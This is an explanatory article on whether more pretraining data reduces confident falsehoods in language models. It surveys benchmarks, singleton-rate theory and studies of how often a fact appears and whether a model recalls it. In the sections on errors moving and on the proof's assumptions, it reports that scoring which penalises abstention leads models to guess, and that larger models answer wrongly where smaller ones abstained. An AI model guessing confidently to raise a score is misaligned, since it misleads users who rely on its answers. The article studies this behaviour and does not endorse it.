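# Does More Pretraining Data Reduce Confident Falsehoods in Language Models, or Move Them?

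## What counts as a confident falsehood and what is being scaled

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer factual questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. Researchers call these answers hallucinations, and a common claim is that they become rarer as developers train models on more text. This claim is hard to test because "false answers", "rarer" and "more text" each have several meanings.

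In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Each reply was a confident falsehood, meaning a false factual statement made without any sign of doubt. The right response was an abstention, meaning a reply that gives no answer, such as "I don't know".

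Some researchers use "hallucination" to mean text without any basis in the training data or the user's question. By that definition, a model that repeats a popular myth from its training data is not hallucinating, even though the myth is false. The claim that more data reduces confident falsehoods is about truth, so falsity is the better criterion.

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Developers measure training text in tokens and now use trillions of them. The result of pretraining is called the base model. Post-training is all the training that follows, such as fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, and it turns the base model into an assistant.

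Pretraining doesn't label sentences as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language account of the birthday research, compares the situation to sorting photographs. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given millions of labelled photographs, but no algorithm can learn to tell a pet's birthday from its photograph, because birthdays follow no pattern. Similarly, a base model rarely misspells because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out Kalai's date of birth from a pattern.

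A model is calibrated if its stated or computed probability of being right matches how often it is right. For example, if a calibrated model gives a set of answers with 75% confidence, it gets 75% of those answers right. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) measured calibration in two ways in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. They asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. They also asked each question 100 times and treated the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence.

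A calibrated model can still produce confident falsehoods. For an unknown birthday, it may assign each day of the year a probability of 1 in 365, which is a fair estimate, and then output one date without expressing any uncertainty.

### Accuracy, error rate and hallucination rate

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 30 | 24 |
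| Abstained | 30 | 6 |
| Accuracy: right answers ÷ all questions | 40% | 70% |
| Error rate: wrong answers ÷ all questions | 30% | 24% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly | 30/60 = 50% | 24/30 = 80% |

Model B is more accurate than model A and makes fewer errors, yet its hallucination rate is far higher because the rate is calculated only over questions a model did not answer correctly. Model A had 60 such questions and abstained on half of them, so its rate is 50%. Model B had only 30 and abstained on six, so its rate is 80%. The two sets of questions are different, and B's are probably harder on average, so a difference in hallucination rate between two models may be partly due to the questions included in each calculation.

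Accuracy matters most to people who want as many answers as possible and can check them, such as researchers looking for leads. The error rate matters to an organisation that passes replies on unchecked, because it is the number of false statements that reach the public per hundred questions. The hallucination rate matters to people who ask near the limits of what the model has stored, such as a lawyer looking for an obscure ruling, and to engineers who want a model to pass a question to a search engine when it lacks the fact. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) suggests using models with low hallucination rates for that kind of work, even where their accuracy is modest.

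A reader judging a single answer needs another number, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. That share is 30 of 70 (43%) for model A and 24 of 94 (26%) for model B.

Sources define the hallucination rate differently. OpenAI's account of the birthday research uses "rate of hallucination" for what the table calls the error rate. Model B hallucinates 24% of the time by that definition and 80% of the time by the definition of Jackson and colleagues. A claim that hallucinations fell from one model to the next can therefore be correct under one definition and wrong under the other.

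### What SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience measure

Much of the evidence on confident falsehoods comes from two tests. One is SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024 (Wei et al.). It consists of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Paid annotators wrote the questions. Each needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, that a web page supported, and that someone could have found by the end of 2023. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped it if the two answers differed.

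SimpleQA's annotators saw replies from four OpenAI models and could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. Because the questions were chosen for difficulty, an error rate on SimpleQA is not an estimate of how often a chatbot misleads users in ordinary conversation.

A grading model labels each reply correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions answered correctly and the share correct among those attempted, and combine the two in an F-score (their harmonic mean). They also propose a simpler score that gives one point for a correct answer, gives zero for a question not attempted and deducts *p* points for an incorrect answer, with *p* set according to how much harm an error does.

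SimpleQA's creators estimated that about 3% of its questions were faulty. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) found more problems, including wrong labels and many redundant questions, such as 119 that asked for the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. The cleaned version keeps 1,000 questions. The paper also notes that most of the original test concerns the "long tail", the many niche facts that each appear rarely in training text.

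AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its first version, from November 2025, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them. They were meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8; a reply of 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect. Models work without search or other tools. They are instructed to be clear if they do not know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

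The main score of that version takes up Wei and colleagues' proposal with *p* set to 1:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that abstained on everything would get 0. In the worked example, model A would get 10 and model B 46, so B scores higher despite its 80% hallucination rate. Partly for this reason, Jackson and colleagues report accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, and they include partially correct answers in the denominator of both.

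In October 2026 Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1* and renamed the index Net Score. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions. The firm dropped questions that models had largely mastered, along with 600 it had already published, and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and a model can score lower on v1.1 without having got worse.

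The tests also treat hedged answers differently. SimpleQA's rules count a reply as incorrect if it contradicts the right answer "in any way, even if the contradiction is hedged". AA-Omniscience's grading instructions include an example reply that disclaims knowing who proposed a thought experiment and then names two candidates, which is graded as not attempted. Some of the answers SimpleQA marks as incorrect are therefore hedged rather than confident. Neither test covers long replies, and Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that does well on short answers also makes fewer errors in long texts.

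### What "more data" can mean

Suppose a training text gives the birthdays of 1,000 people, each in one sentence, and a developer wants to train on twice as many tokens. The extra text could be recipes, which contain no birthdays. It could give the birthdays of 1,000 other people, which doubles the number of distinct facts while each still appears only once. It could restate the original 1,000 birthdays in other words, which adds repetition but no new facts. The developer could also run the original text through training a second time, which doubles the tokens processed but leaves one sentence per birthday in the text.

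Theory predicts different results for these options. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that under certain conditions a calibrated base model will state falsehoods about arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training text. This holds even if the text contains no errors. They found no statistical reason for falsehoods about facts that recur. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give country capitals as an example of facts that recur and that models rarely get wrong.

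The relevant quantity is the singleton rate, the share of mentions of facts in the training data that are the only mention of their fact. In the birthday example, it starts at 100%. Adding recipes or the birthdays of 1,000 new people, each mentioned once, leaves it at 100%. Mentioning every original birthday a second time instead lowers it to zero. A real web crawl adds all three kinds of text, repeating film stars' birthdays and including village doctors' birthdays for the first time, so the token count alone doesn't show whether the singleton rate rose or fell.

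Developers with bigger computing budgets usually increase both the amount of training data and the size of the model, meaning its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training). The computation required for training grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, and increasing only one of them brings diminishing returns. A new release therefore tends to be larger than its predecessor, trained on more text and post-trained differently. If it makes fewer errors, comparing the two models cannot show which change was responsible.

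*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compiles figures for older models that show why it is hard to separate the effect of training data from that of model size. OpenAI trained all four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, and Meta trained every size of LLaMA-2 on 2 trillion. Comparing models within either family can show the effect of size but not of data. In the first LLaMA family, the two smaller models were trained on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion, so size and data increase together.

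The closest thing to a data comparison is between LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, and LLaMA-2, with 70 billion parameters and over 40% more training text. But these models are from different generations, so the choice of text and the training method may also differ. Zhou and colleagues could not list GPT-4's size or the number of tokens it was trained on. A clean test would train models of the same size on different amounts of text and hold everything else fixed, which is expensive at the scale of a commercial product.

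### Four senses in which errors could move

People who doubt that more pretraining data reduces confident falsehoods often say that errors move instead of disappearing. They may mean any of four things, each compatible with a fall in total errors. Most of the evidence below compares models of different sizes, so it illustrates how errors can move but does not show that more text causes the movement.

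Errors may move to rarer facts, so that a model that has learned the capitals makes its remaining mistakes on provincial governors. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) reports an experiment with Pythia, a family of research models that share the same training text. When asked for biographies of people who seldom appear in Wikipedia, the larger models made more factual claims, and a rising share of them were false. The same happened with people of medium prominence, so the result fits a general tendency to make more claims at least as well as it fits a shift towards rarer facts.

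Models' responses may shift from abstentions to wrong answers, so that a question that used to get "I don't know" now gets an invented date. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often avoided questions that later models answered plausibly but wrongly. This evidence is weakened by the fact that they counted stray text that happened not to answer the question as avoidance, even though it doesn't admit ignorance. Also, only two of their five sets of tasks, geography and science, depend much on factual knowledge.

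*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that do not exist, so any substantive answer is wrong. In the Qwen 3 family, larger models generally abstained more often, up to 14 billion parameters. But the largest models tested, Qwen 3 at 32 billion and Llama 3 at 70 billion, answered wrongly much more often, in some cases more often than the smallest models in their families.

Falsehoods might also move to the later parts of long replies. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models the same factual questions on their own and as part of a complex request. A model could give Einstein's year of birth correctly in a short answer but get it wrong in an essay on his life. Answers were less accurate later in a reply, and one wrong answer made the next more likely.

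*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) connects this pattern with model size. Relative to a stronger model, larger models narrowed the gap at the start of a reply by a factor of up to 7, but the deterioration within the reply grew by a factor of up to 39. A very small initial value can produce a factor that large, so it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for the number of errors. Because SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use one-line answers, they would measure the improvement at the start but not the deterioration that follows.

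Errors may also become harder for people or software to detect. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study frequently overlooked wrong answers to difficult questions. Chakrabarti examined semantic entropy, an automatic check that compares several replies to the same question and flags differences in meaning. In passages where the model's computed uncertainty was low but the risk of error stayed high, the check flagged problems about 30% less often, although those passages contained nearly four times as many fabrications. If such errors replace ones that are easier to detect, a falling error count may partly reflect weaker detection.

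There are four competing views of the claim that more pretraining data reduces confident falsehoods. The optimistic view is that more text gives a model more facts and repeats them more often, so confident falsehoods become rarer. A second view is that errors persist because there are always rare facts that the data barely covers, and that more text mainly changes where the errors occur. A third view emphasizes scoring and post-training, on the grounds that they determine whether a model that lacks a fact guesses or abstains. The most suspicious view is that the claim mainly serves to justify acquiring more data, whether or not the data makes answers more accurate.

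## The case that more data means fewer falsehoods

On the optimistic view, more data reduces falsehoods because a fact usually has to appear repeatedly, in different texts, before the right answer becomes the model's most probable one. A larger and more varied body of text repeats more facts often enough for this to happen, so the model can recall more answers instead of inventing them. Kalai and Vempala's result on recurring facts also supports this view.

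Researchers have good evidence that more exposure to a fact improves a model's recall of it, but much less evidence that better recall reduces the number of false answers. That number also depends on how often the model abstains, so an additional right answer means one fewer wrong answer only if the model abstains as often as before.

### How often a fact appears and whether a model recalls it

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software that recognises mentions of people, places and things to count the training documents relevant to factual questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then tested models with public training text on two question sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly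 answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training text, and over 55% of those that had around 10,000.

The count is rough. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. Noise of this kind usually weakens a correlation, so recall may depend on frequency even more strongly than measured.

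Human annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts were not unusually confusing in themselves. The comparison is imperfect because the annotators could read a background text, while the models had to answer from memory.

A better check is to change the training text. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents, drew 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of C4. Then they trained a second model on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did similarly poorly on questions that had few.

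This experiment is good evidence that repeating a fact in the training data makes a model more likely to recall it, at least for common facts. But the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall, and with 100 questions per group, a difference of a few points means little. The experiment also measures what a model loses when text about a fact is removed, which may not equal what it gains when a developer adds text.

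Kandpal and colleagues expected a dataset five times larger to bring only small gains, and they did not conclude that developers should collect more data. The gains would be small because BLOOM's score rose by about 30 points over a thousandfold increase in documents, which is about 10 points for each tenfold increase, or 7 for a fivefold one. They also doubted that more varied sources would help much, because datasets collected independently by different teams covered much the same facts. Across five datasets, the rank correlations between the document counts for TriviaQA questions ran from 0.87 to 0.97. A fact that is rare in one general English collection is therefore usually rare in the others, although a specialised archive might be different.

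Later studies of other models found the same dependence on frequency. In *NanoKnow* (2026), nanochat, a model with open training data, was more than twice as accurate on questions with very frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model rose with how often the training text mentioned a person or thing, and also with how often it used the particular name in the question. A question that uses someone's less common name may therefore get a worse answer.

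### How repeated encounters build up a fact

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens each time a model is trained on a fact. The researchers used OLMo, a model family whose developers publish the training text and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. They resumed training from these checkpoints and inserted passages about invented facts, such as a government of Mars under a leader called Zorgon. Because the facts were invented, whatever the model learned about them came from the inserted passages.

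The researchers used models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, at checkpoints after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. In one version, each passage appeared once. In two others, it appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or in paraphrase. To measure learning, they wrote 1,800 sentences with a missing phrase, called probes. After each step, they recorded the probability the model gave to the correct phrase. A third of the probes repeated a sentence from a passage, a third reworded one, and a third required the model to combine several sentences.

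Each time the model trained on a passage, the probability of the correct phrases rose within a few dozen steps, then fell as training continued on other text. If the passage appeared again before the gain had disappeared, the next rise started from a higher level. The model therefore acquired facts by accumulating what remained of many small gains.

The loss follows a regular pattern. Let R(t) be the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak. Then

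R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

where *a* is the speed of forgetting. The model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting is fast at first and then slows, but the remaining share eventually reaches zero.

Chang and colleagues infer from this a "learnability threshold", the longest gap between encounters with a fact at which gains can still accumulate. Suppose the gain from one encounter vanishes after 100 billion tokens. The gains from a fact that appears every 10 billion tokens will accumulate until the model gives that fact as an answer, but if a fact appears only every 200 billion tokens, each gain will vanish before the next encounter, however long training lasts.

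The threshold is an estimate from fitted lines, and the researchers expect it to vary between kinds of fact. It also depends on training settings, so no fixed number of mentions makes a fact learnable. When the researchers cut the number of text sequences the model processed in each step from 2,048 to 128, the estimated threshold became dozens of times shorter.

In their experiments, a checkpoint that had already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from training on a new fact than one that had trained on 170 billion. (The 7-billion-parameter model did gain more than the smaller one.) The lack of improvement with more data seems to contradict the optimistic view that a model trained on more data learns more facts.

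This is because the gain from each encounter with a fact can stay constant while the number of encounters grows. With longer training, facts that recur often enough keep becoming more probable, and more of them become the model's most probable answer.

For facts beyond the threshold, the composition of the text matters more than its amount. If a developer doubles the text without changing the mix, a fact that appeared once every 200 billion tokens still does. To bring it within the threshold, the developer has to make it more common relative to everything else. Adding recipes to a text full of birthdays spaces the birthdays further apart. Chang and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that larger and more diverse collections make the distribution of facts less lopsided, so that more facts recur often enough. The similarity Kandpal and colleagues found between datasets counts against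 this hypothesis, at least for general web text.

The number of times a fact appears in the training data doesn't fully predict whether a model will learn or keep it, either. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on English Wikipedia after labelling the people, places and things in every passage. They tested a model with 1 billion parameters every 20,000 steps. Between tests, it learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared only one to ten times and lost about 5% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. Wording may explain part of this, because for the most frequent facts, the model did better when the text named both the subject and the answer instead of writing "he" or "the team". These results don't refute the threshold, since Wikipedia is small by the standards of pretraining and even its rare facts recur after fairly short gaps.

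Variety also has a drawback early in training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on computer-generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and three other attributes. The models first learned which answers were common overall, such as which universities appeared most often. Their performance then plateaued before they began to connect particular people with their details. During the plateau, the models were forming the internal links that carry information from a person's name to the place where the model predicts the answer. When the researchers gave a new model these links from a trained one, the plateau disappeared.

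The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people in the text, but it was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Training on a small group first and then on everyone also increased how much the models could recall at the end. More distinct facts therefore help only if training lasts long enough to get past the plateau, and a few heavily repeated facts can speed up the learning of all the others. Most of the models had 44 million parameters, and the training text was very tidy, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown.

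### What happens when only the amount of text changes

Few studies vary the amount of training text while keeping model size fixed. Most of the evidence comes from checkpoints of a single training run.

The clearest figures are in the appendix of *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models at four points in pretraining to compare training objectives. With the standard objective, the models answered the following shares of TriviaQA questions correctly.

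| Training tokens | Model with 1 billion parameters | Model with 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 8.7% | 17.9% |
| 250 billion | 12.6% | 25.9% |
| 375 billion | 13.5% | 27.8% |
| 500 billion | 16.3% | 33.8% |

Training on four times as much text nearly doubled the accuracy of both models. Each doubling added about 8 points for the larger model and about 4 for the smaller one, with no sign of levelling off. The learning rate, which controls how strongly each step changes the model, stayed constant after a short warm-up, so changes in it can't explain the rise. Size also mattered, since the larger model was slightly more accurate after 125 billion tokens than the smaller one was after 500 billion, with roughly the same amount of computation.

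The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model levelled off much sooner on a different test. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, asked its checkpoints about 1,197 facts in 12 languages. In English, it answered about 80% correctly after 209 billion tokens and had improved very little by 1.7 trillion, probably because the test consists largely of well-known facts, such as the capital of France, which a model learns early. TriviaQA contains many questions that the models of Wu and colleagues had not yet learned to answer.

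Frequency again predicted what the model could recall. At the last checkpoint that Liu and colleagues tested, the probability of a correct answer correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of the number of documents that mentioned the fact. For English, a rule that predicted a correct answer whenever at least 108 documents mentioned the fact was right 82% of the time.

Results in other languages show that the composition of the training data matters. Accuracy in Catalan, French and Spanish kept rising with more training, probably because these languages share an alphabet and many names with English. Arabic, Japanese and Korean levelled off very early, and most languages stayed well behind English. The training text was mostly English, and adding more of it did little to improve accuracy in languages without this overlap.

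Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, found that how much training a model needs to learn a fact also depends on the kind of fact. They tested OLMo-7B on only 160 facts. Its accuracy on locations first reached 80% after 25,000 steps, or roughly 105 billion tokens. Its accuracy on the names of authors, film directors and chief executives took 70,000 steps, or roughly 290 billion tokens, to reach that level. The right name was often among the ten most probable answers before it ranked first, which fits the gradual accumulation that Chang and colleagues observed.

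A comparison between separate models suggests that more training text helps most, in relative terms, with rare facts. The Wikipedia models of Gottesman and colleagues correctly answered 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, which mostly tests rare facts. OLMo-2-1B, which is of similar size but was trained on more than a hundred times as much text, answered 13.9% correctly. On questions about frequent facts the relative gap was much smaller, with scores of 66% and 74%. However, the extra text also differed in kind, and OLMo-2-1B still failed to answer 86% of the PopQA questions correctly.

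These studies support the claim that more text improves recall in a model of fixed size, as long as the test includes facts the model hasn't yet learned. They can't show whether the gains came from new facts or from more repetition of old ones, because a longer run on ordinary text supplies both.

### How much coverage matters compared with size

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) estimated the effects of model size and topic coverage together. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, which ranged from "Energy" to "School dropout prevention in rural areas". The models produced 8,913 references. An automated service, SourceVerify, searched for each one in scholarly databases and compared details such as the title, authors and year. The researchers multiplied the resulting authenticity score by a score for relevance to the topic,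 and called the product "quality", which runs from 0 to 1.

For their main analysis they used 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. All 16 are dense models, meaning that they use all their parameters for every token. The best fit was

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Quality is therefore close to zero for small models on obscure topics, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near the top. The idea behind the formula is that facts stored in the same model interfere with one another. More mentions make the signal of a fact stronger, and more parameters reduce the interference.

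The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across combinations of model and topic. Size alone explains 42%, and topic coverage adds another 18%. The rest presumably reflects other differences in training data and method. For instance, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32, while a Qwen model of the same size scored 0.05.

Suppose a Llama model has a quality of 0.50 on some topic, near the middle of the curve. According to the straight-line fits that Smith and colleagues report, a Llama model ten times larger would score about 0.72 on that topic, while the original model would score about 0.58 on a topic with ten times as many works. For the original model to score 0.72, the topic would need roughly 600 times as many works. The sigmoid is steeper in the middle and gives 0.81 and 0.61 instead, but size still has by far the larger effect.

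The models also recalled the best-known works first. Among the genuine references from Llama 3.1, the median work had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Even very large models had trouble with obscure topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works in OpenAlex, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. Their published coefficients give a figure nearer 33 trillion, which is still about twenty times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

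These results are only indirect evidence about training data. The researchers had no access to the models' training text, so they used the number of works in OpenAlex as a proxy. A topic with more works also offers more distinct works to recall, so the measure doesn't separate repetition from the number of facts. And since nobody varied the data experimentally, some other factor linked to coverage may explain the results. The scoring looks sound. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, but the paper's other authors checked it against human reviewers, who agreed with it in 94% of cases and found no fabricated reference that it had passed as real.

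The prompt also left no room to abstain, which is a more serious limitation for the optimistic view. It required ten references and forbade commentary, and the models supplied 98% of the references requested. Under those conditions, a model that can't recall a real work will nearly always invent one or get its details wrong, so better recall automatically means fewer falsehoods. A model that could list four references and stop might show a different pattern. The TriviaQA figures from Wu and colleagues have a similar limitation because they count only correct answers and don't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

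The biography experiments suggest that this gap matters. Zucchet and colleagues also tested their models on people who were absent from the training text. The best a model can do for such people is to give each possible answer a probability that matches how common it is, and the models did roughly this during the plateau. Once training began to teach them about individuals, it also made them overconfident about unseen people, and they gave too much probability to particular wrong answers. They were still less confident about unseen people than about people in the training text, so their confidence carried some information about whether they had seen a person.

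## The case that errors persist and move elsewhere

Some facts will be missing from the training text however much a developer collects, and people will still ask about them. The case that errors persist starts from these missing facts. It rests on a proof that a well-trained base model must state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none, and on studies in which better models make far fewer errors of one kind while another kind stays common. The proof is sound, but it covers only base models, and the minimum error rate it establishes can fall as the text grows. The studies are better evidence that the mix of errors changes than that errors increase in any area.

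### Estimating what the text leaves out

Suppose a developer has collected a million mentions of birthdays from the web. The developer can't list the missing birthdays, but can estimate how likely the next mention is to be of one of them. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the collection's singleton rate, the fraction of mentions that are of a birthday mentioned only once. The estimate originated with Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

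A mention removed at random from the collection can be treated as the next to arrive. It is new to the rest of the collection only if no other mention gives the same fact, and the chance of that is the singleton rate. If 75,000 of the million mentions are the only ones of their fact, about 7.5% of new mentions will concern birthdays that the collection lacks. Statisticians call this share the missing mass. According to the error formula that Kalai and colleagues use, an estimate from a million independent mentions has a 99% chance of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value.

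### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala derived a minimum rate of falsehoods from this estimate. They apply calibration to how often a model generates a statement, rather than how sure it is of an answer. The statements that a calibrated model generates with a given probability appear, on average, equally often in real text.

One of their examples is a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. If half of all such posts describe a lunch that no other post mentions, then about half of future posts will describe lunches missing from the training text. A calibrated model reproduces this proportion, so about half of the lunches it writes about are ones it has never seen. It has no way of knowing who ate what, so nearly all of these stories are false. The result is

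hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (F ÷ H) − 7 ÷ √n

Here the hallucination rate is the share of generated factual statements that are false, F is the number of true facts of this kind, H is the number of possible falsehoods and n is the number of training documents. The inequality holds with at least 99% probability. With a million documents, the last term is under one percentage point, and for lunches F ÷ H is tiny. For birthdays, however, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the third term is 82 percentage points and this version of the bound guarantees almost nothing.

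Kalai and colleagues closed this gap with a more general argument, which compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the items come from real text and are all valid, while the other half are errors picked at random from all E possible errors. Any language model can take this test if an examiner counts an item as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ E. They proved that

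share of generated statements that are errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V ÷ E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The term δ measures miscalibration: it is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the test can go wrong.

- The model may accept an error. Each error has a probability of 1 ÷ 2E of appearing in the test, but the model generates an accepted error with a probability above 1 ÷ E, which is at least twice as much.
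- The model may reject a valid statement. Real text contains that statement twice as often as the test does. A calibrated model's output below the threshold is as large in total as real text's, but the valid statements there can account for at most V ÷ E of it, because each has a probability of at most 1 ÷ E. The rest must be errors.

The misclassification rate for spelling is low, so the guaranteed minimum error rate is low too. If a birthday is missing from the training text, no method of judging dates can do better than chance, so the misclassification rate is close to 50%. The guaranteed minimum error rate is about twice that, or close to 100%.

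Applied to questions with arbitrary answers, the argument gives

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ m − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

where m is the number of possible wrong answers and N is the number of training examples. The training text may contain abstentions, which count as valid replies and don't enter the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of them wrong. The small terms matter for small datasets, though. With a billion examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum is about 19%. With a million examples, it is under 8%.

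The proof relies on the fact that a model's output can't depend on a birthday it has never encountered. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues therefore treat the date as if it were chosen at random after training. No architecture or training method can help a model predict a date chosen that way.

They also describe a calibrated model that errs at only about the singleton rate. It memorises every answer it has seen. For other questions, it abstains as often as the text does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Real models probably err more often, because they seldom retain enough from a single encounter with a fact to recall it, as Chang and colleagues' experiments on forgetting suggest.

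### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. This favours the model, since real text contains mistakes that it can also learn.

Calibration is a stronger assumption, but there is good reason to expect it of base models. Suppose a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold. Multiplying their probabilities by the same factor, and scaling the rest down so that the total stays at one, would improve its predictions. Pretraining optimizes for better predictions, so it should remove a discrepancy this easy to correct.

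A model that abstains on every question makes no errors, but it isn't calibrated, so the bound doesn't apply to it. Kalai and colleagues give the more useful example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and they attribute the guessing that survives post-training largely to how tests score abstentions. The bound therefore doesn't imply that a post-trained assistant must state falsehoods.

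A singleton rate of zero doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Authors, publishers and libraries all list the same books and articles, so references should have a low singleton rate, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Repeating a reference in the training data removes the statistical reason for error but not this storage problem.

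The theory also assumes that facts are arbitrary, but some are not. In chemistry, for example, known compounds make some unknown ones more plausible than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, extended the theory to such cases and tested it by fine-tuning models to propose chemical formulas with given properties. They kept the number of training examples fixed and varied, from 0% to 100%, the share whose combination of elements appeared only once.

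As the singleton rate rose, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b produced more formulas that were absent from its training set. When the researchers tested it on unseen materials from the same database, both correct and false new formulas became more common. This is rare direct evidence that the composition of the data matters when its amount doesn't change. Its relevance to pretraining is limited, because the researchers fine-tuned finished models and counted repeated combinations of elements, not repeated facts. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between falsehoods and the singleton rate.

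### How the minimum changes as the text grows

How quickly more data lowers the singleton rate depends on how unevenly the text mentions different facts. The example below uses assumed numbers.

Suppose all facts are ranked from most to least mentioned, and the chance that a mention concerns the fact at rank r is proportional to r^(−1.24). Under this power law, a fact ranked ten times lower is about 17 times less likely to be mentioned. Suppose also that the list is infinite and each mention is an independent draw from it.

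For such a distribution, the number of distinct facts among N mentions grows in proportion to N^(1/1.24). About 81% of those facts (1 ÷ 1.24) are mentioned exactly once, so the number of these singletons grows in the same proportion. Dividing by N gives a singleton rate proportional to N^(1/1.24 − 1), or about N^(−0.19), so ten times as much text multiplies the rate by 0.64.

| Mentions in the text | Distinct facts | Facts with one mention | Singleton rate |
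|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 93,100 | 75,100 | 7.5% |
| 10 million | 596,000 | 481,000 | 4.8% |
| 100 million | 3.82 million | 3.08 million | 3.1% |
| 1 billion | 24.46 million | 19.73 million | 2.0% |

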